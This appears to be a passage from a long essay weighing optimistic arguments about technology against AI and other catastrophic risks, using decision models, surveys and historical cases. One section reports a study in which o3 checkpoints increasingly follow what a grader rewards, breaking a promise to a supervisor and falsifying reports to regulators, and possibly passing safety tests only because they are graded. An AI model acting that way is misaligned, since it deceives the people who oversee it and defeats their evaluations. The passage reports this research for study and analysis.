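A researcher tested how well such proofs hold up under attack by running a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, on a large number of test inputs. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a memory error in the underlying software that runs the verified code. The verified code itself had no memory errors in 105 million runs, and both bugs he found were outside what the proofs covered, according to the results quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026).

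Formal verification helps defenders, but attackers can still target whatever nobody has proved. A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. People also have to use the verified software, so Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying small, widely used programs and planning from the start how to get the verified versions adopted.

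The evidence from 2026 supports a narrow version of Kurzweil's claim. Defenders who take the trouble to formally verify code can now remove nearly all the memory errors an attacker could exploit in it. But most software has not been verified, and defenders are finding flaws in it faster than they can repair them.

### Why biological defence is slower

Kurzweil told Congress that defenders had stayed a step ahead of computer viruses, but that "we cannot have the same confidence" about the abuse of biotechnology. He said that people developing medicines against a biological attack need approval from the Food and Drug Administration, while terrorists do not. He wanted faster approval and much more spending on antiviral drugs, especially ones that work against many viruses, because there would be no time to develop a new drug for each attack.

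Regulation explains only part of the difference. A software company can copy a fix to millions of machines within hours. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it in December, by which time the world had reported more than 1.5 million deaths. Much of that time went on testing the vaccine on 30,000 volunteers and waiting for enough of them to catch the disease. Factories then had to make the doses, and people in many poor countries waited another year or more.

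The repair-time rule also applies to pathogens. If a dangerous new pathogen appeared every ten years and each vaccine took a year to reach most people, the world would face an average of 0.1 pathogens without a vaccine at any given time. If one appeared every year, the average would be one, so at least one such pathogen would usually be spreading. Cutting the delay to 100 days would help, but an unchecked outbreak that doubled every week would grow about 20,000-fold in that time.

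Defences that work against many pathogens avoid some of this delay. Better ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps can be used without knowing which virus is present. But buildings last for decades, and their owners would have to install the equipment before an outbreak. If prevention fails, doctors can't restore a patient from a backup, as a technician can restore a computer.

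Biological attackers are also slow, because making a pathogen takes materials and laboratory skill, while anyone can copy a malicious program for free. This may be the main reason slow biological defences have been good enough so far. But the advantage shrinks as the skills become more common, and it no longer helps once someone has released a pathogen that spreads by itself.

### Buterin and defence as a job to do

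Some optimists accept that defence may fall behind and treat keeping up as work that somebody has to fund. In his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive accelerationism", or d/acc. He agreed that technology had been enormously good for people, but he thought the direction of progress mattered as much as its speed and the pursuit of profit would not reliably lead in the right direction. He wanted people to deliberately speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software. He preferred defences that do not require a central authority to decide who is dangerous.

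This is a much better argument than a forecast that defence will win, because its supporters can fail and will notice if they do. The work they propose would also be useful even if they have overestimated the danger, since cleaner air, for example, would prevent ordinary colds as well as engineered plagues.

One objection is that people often can't tell a defensive technology from an offensive one. A program that finds software flaws helps whoever runs it, and an attacker could use a vaccine to protect his own side before releasing a disease. Buterin's distinction works best for technologies that are of little use to an attacker. A proof that a particular program is safe is a good example, because an attacker learns from it only that he should look for flaws elsewhere.

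In a January 2025 update, Buterin accepted another objection, that d/acc might be too slow if extremely powerful AI arrived within a few years. He suggested making the people who develop, deploy or use AI legally liable for the harm it does. If that was not enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two, to give people time to prepare. His last resort is therefore restraint, which needs the sort of international verification that the biological weapons treaty lacked. It is also hard to reconcile with his dislike of central control, although he proposed dividing the power among several international bodies.

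### Nielsen's wise optimism

*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) acknowledges the danger more fully. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, calls people foolish optimists if they expect a good future because they deny the risks. He compares them to someone with cancer who decides to "choose optimism" and carries on as though nothing were wrong. He says a wise optimist takes the risks seriously and works to overcome them.

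Nielsen treats safety as something a society can supply well or badly. He argues that people have supplied it remarkably well over recent centuries, through better institutions, more cooperation and better technology, and that most people are much safer than their ancestors were. But markets don't supply every kind of safety, and companies may oppose some kinds. In open-source software, for example, thousands of firms may depend on a library that a few volunteers maintain, and each firm would benefit if somebody else paid to check it. Nielsen's answer is "coceleration", which means speeding up safety along with technological capability.

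Improving safety as fast as the threat grows may not be enough. In the repair example, finding and fixing flaws ten times faster still leaves 300 open. In the missile example, multiplying both attack and defence by ten means the ship takes ten times as many hits. Coceleration reduces the danger only if safety improves faster than the threat grows, or if defenders can eventually close every gap.

Nielsen's deeper worry is "recipes for ruin", his term for simple and cheap instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Whether something is such a recipe can depend on the order in which people invent things. A virus that could devastate one population might do little to another that already had immunity. This is a good reason to build defences early. But Nielsen thinks some recipes might work whatever defences people had built. His extreme example, which he considers implausible,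 is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. He finds it plausible that some form of grey goo could be easy to make and very hard to stop. He says the only protection against dangers like these may be to hold back the research that leads to them.

A sceptic could reply that Nielsen gives little evidence that such recipes exist. He admits he is relying on intuition, and says that a detailed argument would mean conveying "an entire culture" of scientific experience. He also says detailed evidence is scarce because anyone who had worked out a convincing recipe would have good reason not to publish it. That is true, but it would be equally true if no recipes existed. Even for someone who shares his intuition, it is hard to know which research to hold back before anyone has found a recipe, and afterwards it may be too late.

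## Andreessen and the claim that every technology has risks

Nielsen would treat a few technologies differently because there might be no defence against them. The investor Marc Andreessen denies that AI is one of them. In June 2023 he published an essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He was responding to a "hysterical freakout" that he thought had reached Washington, according to Shin's *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (2023).

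### What the two essays grant

Andreessen concedes more than his title suggests. He accepts that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a moral panic can begin with a legitimate concern. He lists five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful content, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four and agrees with the fifth.

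On the fifth risk, that bad people will use AI to do bad things, Andreessen argues that anyone can learn to build AI from free books and videos, so only a world government that monitored every computer could stop it. He adds that most of the bad uses are already crimes and that defenders can use AI too. Laws against bioweapons do deter people, but prosecuting someone after a pandemic can't reverse the harm. Andreessen then adds a sixth risk, that China will dominate AI, and calls it the greatest. So he does think AI could do harm on the scale of a civilisation if the wrong people controlled it.

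Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) went further and wrote that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created. His examples include the Green Revolution for starvation, vaccines for pandemics and electric lighting for darkness. He listed "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology, and called any slowing of AI that leads to deaths a form of murder.

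All of Andreessen's examples are problems that left people alive to solve them, and some could wait. People lived with dark evenings for thousands of years before anyone invented the light bulb. Even if every problem has a technical solution, the solution may not arrive in time, and companies may not look for it unprompted. DuPont largely stopped looking for CFC substitutes until regulation seemed likely.

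In the manifesto, Andreessen also attacks the precautionary principle, the idea that people should restrict a possible danger before they have proof of it. He says its inventors wanted to stop civilian nuclear power, but historians usually trace it to West German policy on air pollution in the 1970s. His stronger objection is that a strict version would have prevented nearly all progress, since nobody can prove that a new technology is harmless.

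### The symmetry claim in steps

Andreessen never sets out his main argument formally, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Every important technology has done harm, sometimes serious harm.
2. Societies that adopted these technologies anyway ended up much better off.
3. AI resembles them in every respect that affects how dangerous it is.
4. So societies that adopt AI will probably end up much better off too, and AI needs no special restrictions.

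The first two premises are broadly true, and they are a useful check on people who demand perfect safety from one technology while tolerating a worse one, as many opponents of nuclear power did with coal. The third premise is doubtful, and Andreessen makes it harder to believe. He calls AI possibly the most important thing our civilisation has created, and expects it to become "the control layer for everything in the world". If AI has far more power to do good than earlier technologies, we need a reason to think its power to do harm is ordinary.

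Andreessen argues that AI's risks are like those of any other technology because people own and control it too. His critics doubt that premise, so he can't use the comparison to answer them.

### Staking everything on a good bet

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepts the first two premises. In *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023), he agreed that technology has been a great bet and that excessive fear of nuclear power did harm. His objection is about how much a society stakes.

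A gambler starts with $1,000 and has a 75% chance of winning each bet, gaining the amount he staked if he wins and losing it if he doesn't. These odds are excellent, but if he stakes everything each time, a single loss ruins him, and his chance of winning ten times in a row is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

In 1956 the physicist John Kelly worked out what share of his money a gambler should stake to make it grow fastest in the long run. When a win pays the same as the stake, that share is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which here is 0.75 − 0.25, or half.

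| Share staked each time | Average result after ten bets | Middle result | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $57,700 | $0 | 94% |
| Half | $9,300 | $6,400 | 0% |

Staking everything gives the higher average only because a lucky 6% of gamblers finish with just over $1 million each. The rest have nothing.

With most technologies, society risks only part of what it has. Alexander imagines ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly. Some people die in accidents from the ones that go badly, and everyone else benefits from the ones that go well. If all ten instead killed everyone when they went badly, humanity would have one chance in 1,024 of surviving.

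In his manifesto, Andreessen praises risk, leaps into the unknown, and "embracing variance." This is good advice for a venture capitalist, who can lose his whole investment in nine companies and still profit from the tenth, but bad advice for anyone risking something they have only one of.

Mathematics doesn't determine what people should value. Someone who cares only about the average result should stake everything every time, even though she will almost certainly end up with nothing. Critics also reply that AI is not a single bet, because developers can stake a small share by releasing a weak system and learning from it before they build a stronger one. This approach, like Wildavsky's trial and error, works only if a small trial shows what a large one would do. Refusing the bet also carries risk if AI could protect people from other dangers.

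### How small a risk has to be

Every act carries some tiny chance of catastrophe. Alexander concedes that the first vaccination could conceivably have created a pathogen that killed everyone. A rule against taking any such chance would forbid everything, so critics of AI need to show that the risk from AI is not tiny.

Physicists have had to decide how small a risk of catastrophe must be to be acceptable. According to *Ronak_Mehta's Shortform* (2025), Arthur Compton, a leader of the atomic bomb project, reportedly would proceed only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below about three in a million. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, later denied there had been any such threshold, saying ignition was impossible.

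Decades later, people worried that a collider at Brookhaven might start a reaction that would destroy the Earth. To reassure them, physicists said the chance was below two in 100 million. Adrian Kent replied that even this was not small, because with about 6 billion people alive, it could mean an average of 120 deaths.

AI researchers give much higher numbers. Alexander cites Katja Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of control over our future, at 10% or higher. Ten percent is more than 30,000 times Compton's reported limit.

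A survey of opinions doesn't measure the risk, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. But even a risk a thousand times lower than 10% would be about 33 times Compton's limit. Someone who says the risk is tiny therefore needs a good reason to think these researchers are wrong by a very large factor.

### Cowen and radical uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that anyone can make such estimates. In a March 2023 post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, he argued that AI was bringing back an age of radical change, and that nobody could foresee its results, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. He considered extinction a distant possibility, but thought the same of every other specific future. He added that destruction is easier to imagine than creation, so people become gloomier the longer they discuss the future. He concluded that we should go ahead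 with AI.

Alexander replied that Cowen had committed the "safe uncertainty fallacy", his term for inferring "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". He pointed out that if astronomers saw a huge alien starship approaching, we would be radically uncertain about it but would not relax.

The label is a little unfair, because Cowen didn't promise that AI would be safe. He thought no argument about such a distant future was strong enough to justify stopping. He is right that a long chain of plausible steps can still end in an unlikely conclusion.

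Radical uncertainty weakens the forecast of enormous benefits just as much as the forecast of disaster, and it doesn't make the risk small. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 0.01%, 1% or 20% should act as if it were about 7%. Cowen could fairly ask where the 20% came from. To answer him, critics need evidence about how AI systems behave, and uncertainty is a good reason to collect it while mistakes can still be fixed.

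### The record of moral panics

Andreessen says that every technology that matters, "from electric lighting to automobiles to radio to the Internet", has set off a moral panic. He cites Pessimists Archive, which collects old warnings about new inventions. The collection shows that people often fear new technology for bad reasons, but Andreessen admits that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about.

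Most of these warnings concerned morals, health or children's attention, and hardly any were about extinction. Some of the fears were correct. In October 1889 an electric current killed a lineman named John Feeks above a crowded Manhattan street. New Yorkers were alarmed, and the city cut down many dangerous overhead wires. People who feared that cars would kill pedestrians were also right. Road crashes now kill about 1.2 million people a year, though most societies think cars are worth having. Andreessen's list of panics omits nuclear weapons, the invention most obviously able to destroy a society. Elsewhere in the essay he credits them with helping to end one world war and prevent another.

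An archive of mistaken fears also leaves out the accurate ones. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would poison people so gradually that almost everyone would be using it before the public noticed. An official committee found no good grounds for banning it, and drivers kept using it for decades. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

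To find out how often warnings are right, a researcher would need to count correct warnings as well as mistaken ones, and separate predictions of extinction from predictions of minor social harms. It would also help to know who gave the warnings. Many of the people alarmed about AI build it or study it for a living, whereas bicycle makers generally did not expect bicycles to threaten civilisation.

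### The claim that AI can't want anything

Andreessen dismisses extinction mainly because he considers the idea a "category error". He argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. In his view, AI has no goals because it is not alive, and it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will".

AI isn't alive, but a system doesn't have to be alive to pursue a goal. A chess program reliably steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. In this sense, a system has a goal if it adjusts its actions as circumstances change so that it still brings about the same result, even if it has no feelings or survival instinct. Reinforcement learning, like evolution, can produce such behaviour. An automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

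Developers hope the model will learn to do what they intended, but it might instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell which it has learned by watching what it does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell the two apart. They used versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

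The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and users preferred double ones. The other copy's documents said the reverse. If the copies used different quotation marks, the difference showed whose preference the model followed. The documents gave the grader and users opposite preferences because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that users liked it too.

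Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier versions did across 14 coding tests and three matters of style. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and the company's leadership, the results changed comparatively little over training.

Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

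| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version kept its promises mostly when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. A second test, on falsifying reports to regulators, produced the same pattern.

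*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, gives a simpler example. When a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

The evidence has limits. The increase over training was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. When the researchers checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified the right party, but it did poorly with the model trained to please users. The versions of o3 in the study had no safety training, so a released model might behave differently. And the study can't show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

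The study doesn't suggest that o3 would try to kill anyone, but it does refute the argument that software can't pursue goals because it isn't alive. Unlike o3, a toaster doesn't work differently after someone changes its information about what earns a reward. The fear of extinction also doesn't depend on AI hating people, since a powerful system could do great harm while pursuing something else.

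Andreessen also asks what testable hypothesis his opponents have and what would falsify it. Højmark and colleagues tested one such hypothesis, that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what they believe the grader rewards. If the later versions had been no more sensitive than the early ones, the hypothesis would have failed. This tests one step in the argument, not whether AI will cause extinction.

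The result also makes it harder to treat AI development as a series of small bets. A model that optimizes for its grader's approval can do well on a safety test because it is being graded, so developers may learn little about how it would act when nobody was grading it or when people could no longer correct it.

### Baptists, Bootleggers and money

Andreessen borrows another argument from economics. Baptists supported Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, because they thought drink was wicked, and bootleggers benefited because it let them sell illegal drink. In his version for AI, Baptists sincerely believe that regulation will prevent a disaster, while Bootleggers want it to protect them from competitors. He counts many paid safety researchers as Bootleggers and compares the AI safety movement to an apocalyptic cult.

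Andreessen admits that attacking people's motives is not enough and that the Baptists may be right. Regulation can favour large companies even when the danger is real. The Baptists-and-bootleggers theory helps to predict who will gain from a rule, but it doesn't show whether the danger exists. Andreessen also has a financial interest, since his firm invests in AI companies and would lose money if regulation held them back, but that doesn't make his arguments wrong.

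The dispute over motives resumed in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The science writer Philip Ball replied in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry had imposed the story of extinction on the public. He argued that technology companies encourage the myth that only a few geniuses can understand the companies' creations, and that the danger makes those geniuses seem more important. Other critics suspected that the companies warned of extinction to advertise their products' power, distract people from present harms, or obtain rules that would keep out competitors.

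Alexander thinks the charge of a corporate plot is plainly false. Most of the researchers in the 2024 survey were academics with no company affiliation. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to warn about them, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, runs an AI company but isn't worried.

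This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere. Warnings that cost the speaker money are especially hard to explain as marketing. But sincere people can be wrong, and a company can sincerely fear its product while still hoping for rules that suit it. Alexander's evidence is also only a partial answer to Ball, who thinks the industry's leaders have come to believe their own myth. Ball himself mentions a better one, which is that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking were giving such warnings years ago, though neither was selling AI.

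People have questioned the motives of the other side too. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack on people who warn about AI. All nine became much more common after Coxon resigned. Many of the posts came from accounts with ties to the White House, AI industry lobbying groups or Andreessen's firm, which helps fund some of those groups. Johnston also found critics with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the political left who call the fear of extinction industry hype.

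A sudden rise in similar posts suggests a coordinated campaign but does not prove one, because connected people often post about the same news at the same time. Johnston also has a side in the argument, since he founded the Midas Project, which campaigns for AI companies to behave more responsibly. He acknowledges that well-funded groups are promoting warnings about AI too.

A chief executive's warning, like any prediction of doom, is not evidence either way if he would give it whether or not disaster was likely. The same is true of an investor's reassurance.

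Andreessen's warning about Bootleggers is more useful when governments choose between rules. A licence that costs every developer millions of dollars would protect the largest companies from competition, even if the danger is real. A rule that covered only the most expensive training runs would protect them less, because few start-ups could afford such runs.

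## Models of delay and the claim that caution costs lives

Andreessen's harshest charge against slowing AI is that allowing deaths AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". In his manifesto, he named car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war among the causes of death that AI could fix.

Calling delay "murder" adds little, because if holding back a cure is murder, so is rushing out a machine that kills people. But Andreessen is right that people also die because of delay, and cautious people often don't count those deaths. Comparing delay with speed requires estimating how many people would die under each.

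### Germany's nuclear closures

Some of the best evidence that caution can kill comes from nuclear power. Germany shut almost half of its reactors immediately after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and closed the last of them in 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Comparing these predictions with what happened, they found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

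An early version of the study estimated that the extra air pollution caused about 1,100 deaths a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. That version valued those deaths at $8.7 billion, or about $8 million each, out of a total annual cost of $12.2 billion. The published version gives a lower total of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. Jarvis and colleagues concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

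A rough check supports them. At the worldwide rate of one core-melt accident per 6,700 reactor-years, the ten reactors that Germany had closed by the end of 2017 would have had an accident about once every 670 years. If the closures caused 1,100 deaths a year, they would prevent more deaths than they caused only if each accident killed more than 700,000 people.

Other estimates are higher because they make a different comparison. In 2019 Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato calculated that Germany and Japan could have prevented about 28,000 deaths between 2011 and 2017 by cutting coal instead of nuclear power. The nuclear closures also raised electricity prices in Japan. Matthew Neidell and two colleagues found that people there used less energy as a result, and that this caused more deaths in very cold weather than the accident itself had caused.

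So caution did lead to deaths in this case, and researchers could show it because reactors had a long safety record and coal's effects on health were well known. With AI, nobody could recover from extinction, and the medical benefits of a future system are still forecasts, so any calculation has to start from assumptions.

### A break-even point for AI

About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8.2 billion alive. Suppose that AI would save all of them, so a year's delay costs 60 million lives. Suppose also that researchers use the year to reduce the chance that AI causes human extinction. The delay then saves more living people than it loses if

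cut in extinction risk × 8.2 billion > 60 million

Each percentage point of the cut saves 82 million people on average, so the cut must be more than about 0.7 points.

On these assumptions, whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk, not on how large the risk is. The reduction has to be at least 0.7 percentage points. If the risk is 10% and a year's work removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by one point and waiting is worthwhile. If the work removes only a twentieth, the risk falls by half a point and waiting isn't worthwhile. If the whole risk is below 0.7%, no amount of progress in that year could justify the delay.

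Other assumptions move the threshold a long way.

| What the calculation counts | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Lives, if AI would prevent every death | 0.73 points |
| Lives, if AI would prevent one death in ten | 0.07 points |
| Years of life, if AI would give those it saves 15 more years | 0.27 points |
| Years of life, if AI would let everyone live about 1,400 years | 0.73 points |
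| Lives, including 100 billion future people | 0.06 points |

AI is unlikely to prevent every death in its first year, since people would still have to test new treatments, manufacture them and deliver them to poor countries. Most people who die in a given year are old, so the third row assumes that AI would give them 15 more years on average, whereas extinction would take about 40 years from the average living person.

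The fourth row uses a more ambitious forecast. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates that people would live about 1,400 years on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. This makes each death during the delay a much greater loss. But extinction would take the same 1,400 years from everyone else, so the threshold returns to 0.73 points, and the longer lifespan does not by itself favour haste.

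Counting future people favours caution, because extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a year's delay would only make them wait a year for the benefits. The last row assumes 100 billion future people, about as many as have ever lived.

All these figures assume that people use the delay well and that careless developers don't carry on while careful ones wait.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

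AI could also make people much richer. Charles Jones, a Stanford University economist who studies growth, asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much risk of extinction this gain would justify.

In Jones's first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, about five times the American average, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the 1%. Society can run the AI for as long as it likes, then switch it off and keep the wealth.

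Each extra year of running the AI gives people 10% more to consume in exchange for a 1% chance of losing everything. This is a good trade as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. In the United States, economists value a year of life at around $250,000, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the ratio is about six. It rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to live for. When it reaches ten, society should switch the AI off.

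How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called gamma (γ). If γ is 1, doubling people's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing however rich they already are. The ratio then reaches ten after 40 years, when people are 55 times as rich and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. If γ is 2, extra consumption loses its value much faster, and society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

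The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should switch the AI on only if a year of life is worth less than five times a year's consumption. It is already worth six times as much, so society should never switch the AI on, even if γ is 1.

When γ is above 1, money can raise wellbeing only up to a ceiling. If γ is 2 and being dead counts as 0, an average American is at 6, and someone with infinite wealth would be at 7. To move from 6 to 7, people should accept at most a one in seven chance of death. In Jones's second model, ordinary growth would eventually provide half of that gain anyway, so the acceptable risk falls to one in 14, or about 7%.

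In the second model, people take a single risk when they adopt AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking if the only alternative is never to adopt it. The row for a γ of 1.5, a common middle estimate, applies Jones's formula to a value he did not report.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite wealth at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
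| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% |

Longer lives change the result far more than money does. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years. Extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and they are also what extinction would take away. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a later paper with a similar model, confirms that money alone justifies little risk. It reports very low tolerance of extinction whenever γ is above 1, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

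The 29% figure compares AI now with no AI ever, so it isn't a reason to hurry. Someone who would accept a 29% risk rather than give up AI for good should still wait a year if that would reduce the risk to 20%. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can't fall any further. Houlden (2024) added the option of pausing to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, and an August 2025 correction reports that the best choice under some assumptions does include a pause.

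The "now or never" comparison has its strangest effect when people care a lot about the distant future. Jones finds that the risk they should accept falls towards zero if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but exceeds 90% if AI halves the death rate, because every later generation would live longer too. This result assumes that without AI the death rate would stay the same forever. If ordinary medicine could halve it within a few centuries, AI would only bring that date forward, and most of the benefit to later generations would disappear.

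Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is 10% either way, although in the second case the survivors could rebuild and have children. He points out that many people disagree, and that their view would justify more caution.

### Hurrying through a dangerous period

*Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, goes further than Jones and argues that faster progress can reduce the total danger. Trammell is an economist, and Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm.

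Suppose a society has weapons able to destroy it but no good defences yet, and so faces a 0.5% chance of destruction each year (an invented figure). If it takes 100 years to develop the defences, it has a 61% chance of surviving that long. If it takes 50 years, the chance is 78%. If the society stops developing technology altogether, the risk stays at 0.5% a year and it will almost certainly be destroyed eventually.

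Going backwards doesn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

Their other reason is that richer people spend more on safety. When people are poor, they badly need what a risky technology provides. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk can therefore rise at first and later fall, even if new technology would always make the world more dangerous without new precautions.

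*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discusses earlier models by Jones and Aschenbrenner in which societies care more about safety as they grow richer. It notes that if this is right, safety may already deserve more weight than growth. The same idea can therefore support either being cautious now or growing faster so that people become more cautious sooner.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ran a simulation in which the yearly risk is now about 0.1% and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, because people skip ten dangerous years. By this estimate, delaying all technology by a year would lower the chance of survival by less than 0.1 percentage points. A pause in AI alone could easily raise it by more than that if the pause made AI even slightly safer.

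The argument also depends on where the danger comes from. Nuclear weapons are dangerous for as long as they exist, so reaching a safer world sooner reduces the risk from them. But some technologies may be dangerous mainly when people first build or release them, and a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, might well be one of these. If each invention carries a fixed chance of catastrophe, making the same inventions faster leaves the total risk unchanged, while stopping lowers it. Haste can also make each step more dangerous, for instance if developers skip tests. If going twice as fast makes each year four times as dangerous, the total risk doubles, even though the dangerous period is half as long.

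Speeding up one technology is also different from speeding up all of them. In another of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while other technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. A company that makes AI more capable without improving its safety at the same rate can't rely on the optimistic result.

Growth makes people safer in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model largely because a wealthy society restricts dangerous technology more severely. They therefore say that they are not arguing against regulation. They say Andreessen's manifesto might be read as opposing any large sacrifice for safety, and that their paper does not support that view. Their model assumes that governments choose the best policy. If governments respond badly enough for long enough, faster growth can increase the danger.

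Advocates of faster AI have still found the paper useful. The newsletter *Faster, Please!* discussed it under the headline "AI acceleration: the solution to AI risk". In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that some positive rate of growth minimises the total risk, and that this rate may easily be high. Growing faster than that makes people richer but less safe, so a reader would need to know whether AI development is above or below that rate to judge whether acceleration reduces risk.

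### Bostrom in 2003 and 2026

Nick Bostrom has written two papers on delay that seem to contradict each other. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with what looks like the strongest possible argument for speed. The stars near us are burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. On a conservative estimate, each second of delay in settling our local group of galaxies loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

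Bostrom then argued for safety instead. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a tiny part of the future, while extinction wastes all of it. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so he concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

In 2026 he compared superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Some 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die without a medical breakthrough. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if it goes well. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it increases average life expectancy as long as

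(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit drops to 33%.

The two papers differ because they count different people. In 2003 Bostrom mainly asked what would be best if possible future people count as much as living ones. In 2026 he considered only people who already exist, who gain nothing from a future they don't live to see.

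Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. By the 2003 paper's reasoning, that reduction would justify even a delay a million times longer. But the ten-year delay could be terrible for people alive today. If superintelligence would have saved everyone who dies in those ten years, about 600 million people would die because of the delay, while the lower extinction risk would save 82 million on average.

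Bostrom had not changed his mind since 2003, when he wrote that anyone concerned only with existing people should put more emphasis on speed. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he said he would not argue that this focus on existing people is the correct view, but that it may be part of a better one. A commenter there feared that people would quote the paper's surgery comparison as a general case for acceleration. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as mostly favouring a rush, and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

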